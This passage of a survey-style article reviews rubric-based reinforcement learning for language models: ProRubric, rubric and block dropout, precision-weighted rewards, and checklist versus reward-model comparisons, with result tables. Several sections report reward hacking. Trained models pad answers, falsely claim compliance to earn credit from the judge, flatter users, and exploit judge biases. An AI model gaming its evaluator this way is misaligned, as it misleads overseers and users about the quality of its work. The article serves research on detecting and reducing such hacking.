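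The researchers' full method, ProRubric, has an AI model rewrite each medical checklist as two to five groups, such as recognizing an emergency or planning tests. Each group ends with a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. The groups' points are still added together, so a high score on one can make up for failing another.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
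|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| Sum, plus one criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

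ProRubric beat the sum on both measures, but its appropriateness score was still 17.3 points below the untrained model's. Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem to be essential. Having the judge read the original checklist and give a single score also worked about as well. In ProRubric and both alternatives, no criterion earns points entirely by itself.

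Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, recovered 8.2 points when criterion scores were summed. This criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness test measures, so the gain isn't surprising, but it supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics leave important things out. Omissions and summing both appear to matter, and fixing both worked better than fixing either alone.

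The size of the fall in appropriateness depends heavily on which model is the judge. The scores above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the judge was from the same family as the training judge, the score fell from 78.0 to 69.8, less than a third of the fall measured with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Another result suggests that repeatedly optimizing against a rubric causes the damage. The researchers also trained the model to imitate example answers, each chosen from six because it had the highest rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the model's HealthBench score was about as good as ProRubric's. Using a rubric to select examples therefore didn't cause the harm that 300 steps of reinforcement learning did, though the examples may simply have been good ones. However, the imitation model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test.

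### Writing and dialogue

Training on a sum didn't make answers worse in every subject. The researchers trained a separate model for each of four subjects and had two judges, with no rubric, compare it with the untrained model. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
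| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the trained model for dialogue and, overwhelmingly, for writing. On a general measure of appropriateness, the writing model gained 16.0 points, while the dialogue model lost 7.1, mostly because it included unnecessary material. In science, the judges disagreed about whether more complete answers were worth their extra length.

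*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not establish why writing improved. The writing rubrics gave almost no reward for merely naming an item, but like the medical rubrics, they rewarded unrequested material. Extra material may do less harm in a story than in advice to a frightened parent. It can even be useful, as on ResearchQA, a test of broad scholarly answers, where the summed rubric scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1.

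### Claims of compliance and other side effects

A model can also learn to include claims in its answers that they meet the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a science model that learned first from answers a teacher model had written to satisfy rubrics, and then from a rubric reward. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for claims about their own correctness, length or compliance. When the researchers told the judge not to give credit for such claims alone, the model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A model whose initial teaching was based on its own answers made such claims in only 1.7% of answers, and its score barely changed.

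Some remedies change what the reward measures. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) combines rubric coverage (recall, $C$) with the share of the answer's content that is necessary and correct (precision, $P$). With equal weights, the reward is

$$\frac{2PC}{P+C}.$$

A padded answer with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.3 would score 0.45, while a tighter one with coverage of 0.7 and precision of 0.8 would score about 0.75. Padding therefore lowers the score even if no criterion forbids it, though the judge has to decide what is necessary.

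Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some parts of the rubric score systematically fell as the total rose. One of their remedies uses overall preferences between answers to find qualities missing from the rubric, so holistic judgments can help fill gaps in a checklist.

The start of reward hacking is hard to identify if nobody knows the judge's weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the judge a known bias so researchers can see when the model starts to exploit it.

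### Rubric Dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, kept the rubric unchanged but randomly ignored some of its criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then earns nothing on the steps that omit that criterion. The method grades all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, since otherwise some would score higher just because their criteria were easier.

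They trained models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge for testing. Without dropout, the largest model's score from the stronger judge on a hard set of HealthBench prompts peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The stronger judge's average scores for that model over steps 400 to 600 were:

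| Subject | No dropout | 30% of criteria dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, the peak scores with and without dropout were nearly equal, so a developer who stopped training at the right time would do about as well without dropout. Finding that time requires regular tests with a stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much per word here. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

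Dropping 60% of the criteria produced worse medical results than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained. A method that gave more weight to criteria on which answers differed did even worse.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria cover the same requirement and a program independently drops each with a 50% chance, all three disappear only $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of the time. *Block Dropout* groups similar criteria and drops them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the researchers' main comparisons.

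The medical gains are small enough to be partly luck, and most settings were run only once. The largest medical gain from ordinary dropout was 3.0 points, from a mid-sized model that scored 26.2% with dropout and 23.2% without. A second dropout run with the same settings scored 23.1%. The largest gain from Block Dropout, 2.8 points, is measured against that second run, and Block Dropout scored lower than the first run. The science results are more convincing because both dropout rates helped at all three model sizes.

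### Rewards based on an overall verdict

Developers trained models on overall judgments before they used rubrics. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices and gives each new answer a single score. Nobody has to list what makes an answer good, but the score also reflects anything else that correlates with people's choices.

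Length is the best-documented example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that this kind of training greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the original data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that pad their text with repetition, elaborate formatting and empty phrases because reward models score padded text higher. Both checklists and overall scores can therefore lead to padding, but a checklist encourages a model to add relevant items, while an overall score can reward padding with no content.

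Overall rewards can also encourage flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In the same research, a preference model scored flattering answers above truthful ones. A checklist written without reference to the user's opinions leaves less room for flattery, though the judge applying it could still have the same bias.

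Correcting one bias can produce another. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes models that were trained on a small LLM judge's rewards and learned to write long replies, repeat recent lines and be excessively polite. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the models learned other ways to exploit the judge. A much stronger judge was harder to exploit, which is also the case when judges use rubrics.

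*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds against overall comparisons. If a judge combines $K$ equally important criteria into one verdict, differences on the other criteria obscure the one that training is meant to improve. The paper informally estimates that the verdict then carries about $1/K^2$ as much information about that criterion, or a hundredth with ten criteria. It also warns that training can raise an absolute score regardless of quality, so it rewards answers for beating other answers to the same prompt.

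### Direct comparisons

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares the same AI judge with and without a checklist. In each case, the judge chose between pairs of answers, and a small model learned from its choices. Two tests measured how well the model then followed instructions:

| Training | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
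| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Only the checklist improved results on all five tests in the study. But one reward model did much better than the checklist on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, so the paper's title is too broad. The study trained on answers collected beforehand, which gives a model fewer chances to discover a judge's weaknesses than writing new answers at every step. Even so, early versions sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request without unnecessary material.

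Gunjal and colleagues compared rewards in full reinforcement learning. After training on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, the model's scores on 1,000 others were:

| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only general instructions | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric generated from a reference answer | 35.9% |
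| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

In every row, the judge gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10, so the differences come from what the judge read, not from adding up criteria. In the study's main experiments, a single score also did better overall than a weighted sum of separate verdicts. That matches the medical results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and suggests that the loss of information described in *Rubric Curriculum RL* does less harm in practice than rewarding each item separately.

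HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, which probably favors models trained on rubrics. In one set of experiments, training with the best rubric method beat training with an overall score without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that has no rubric.
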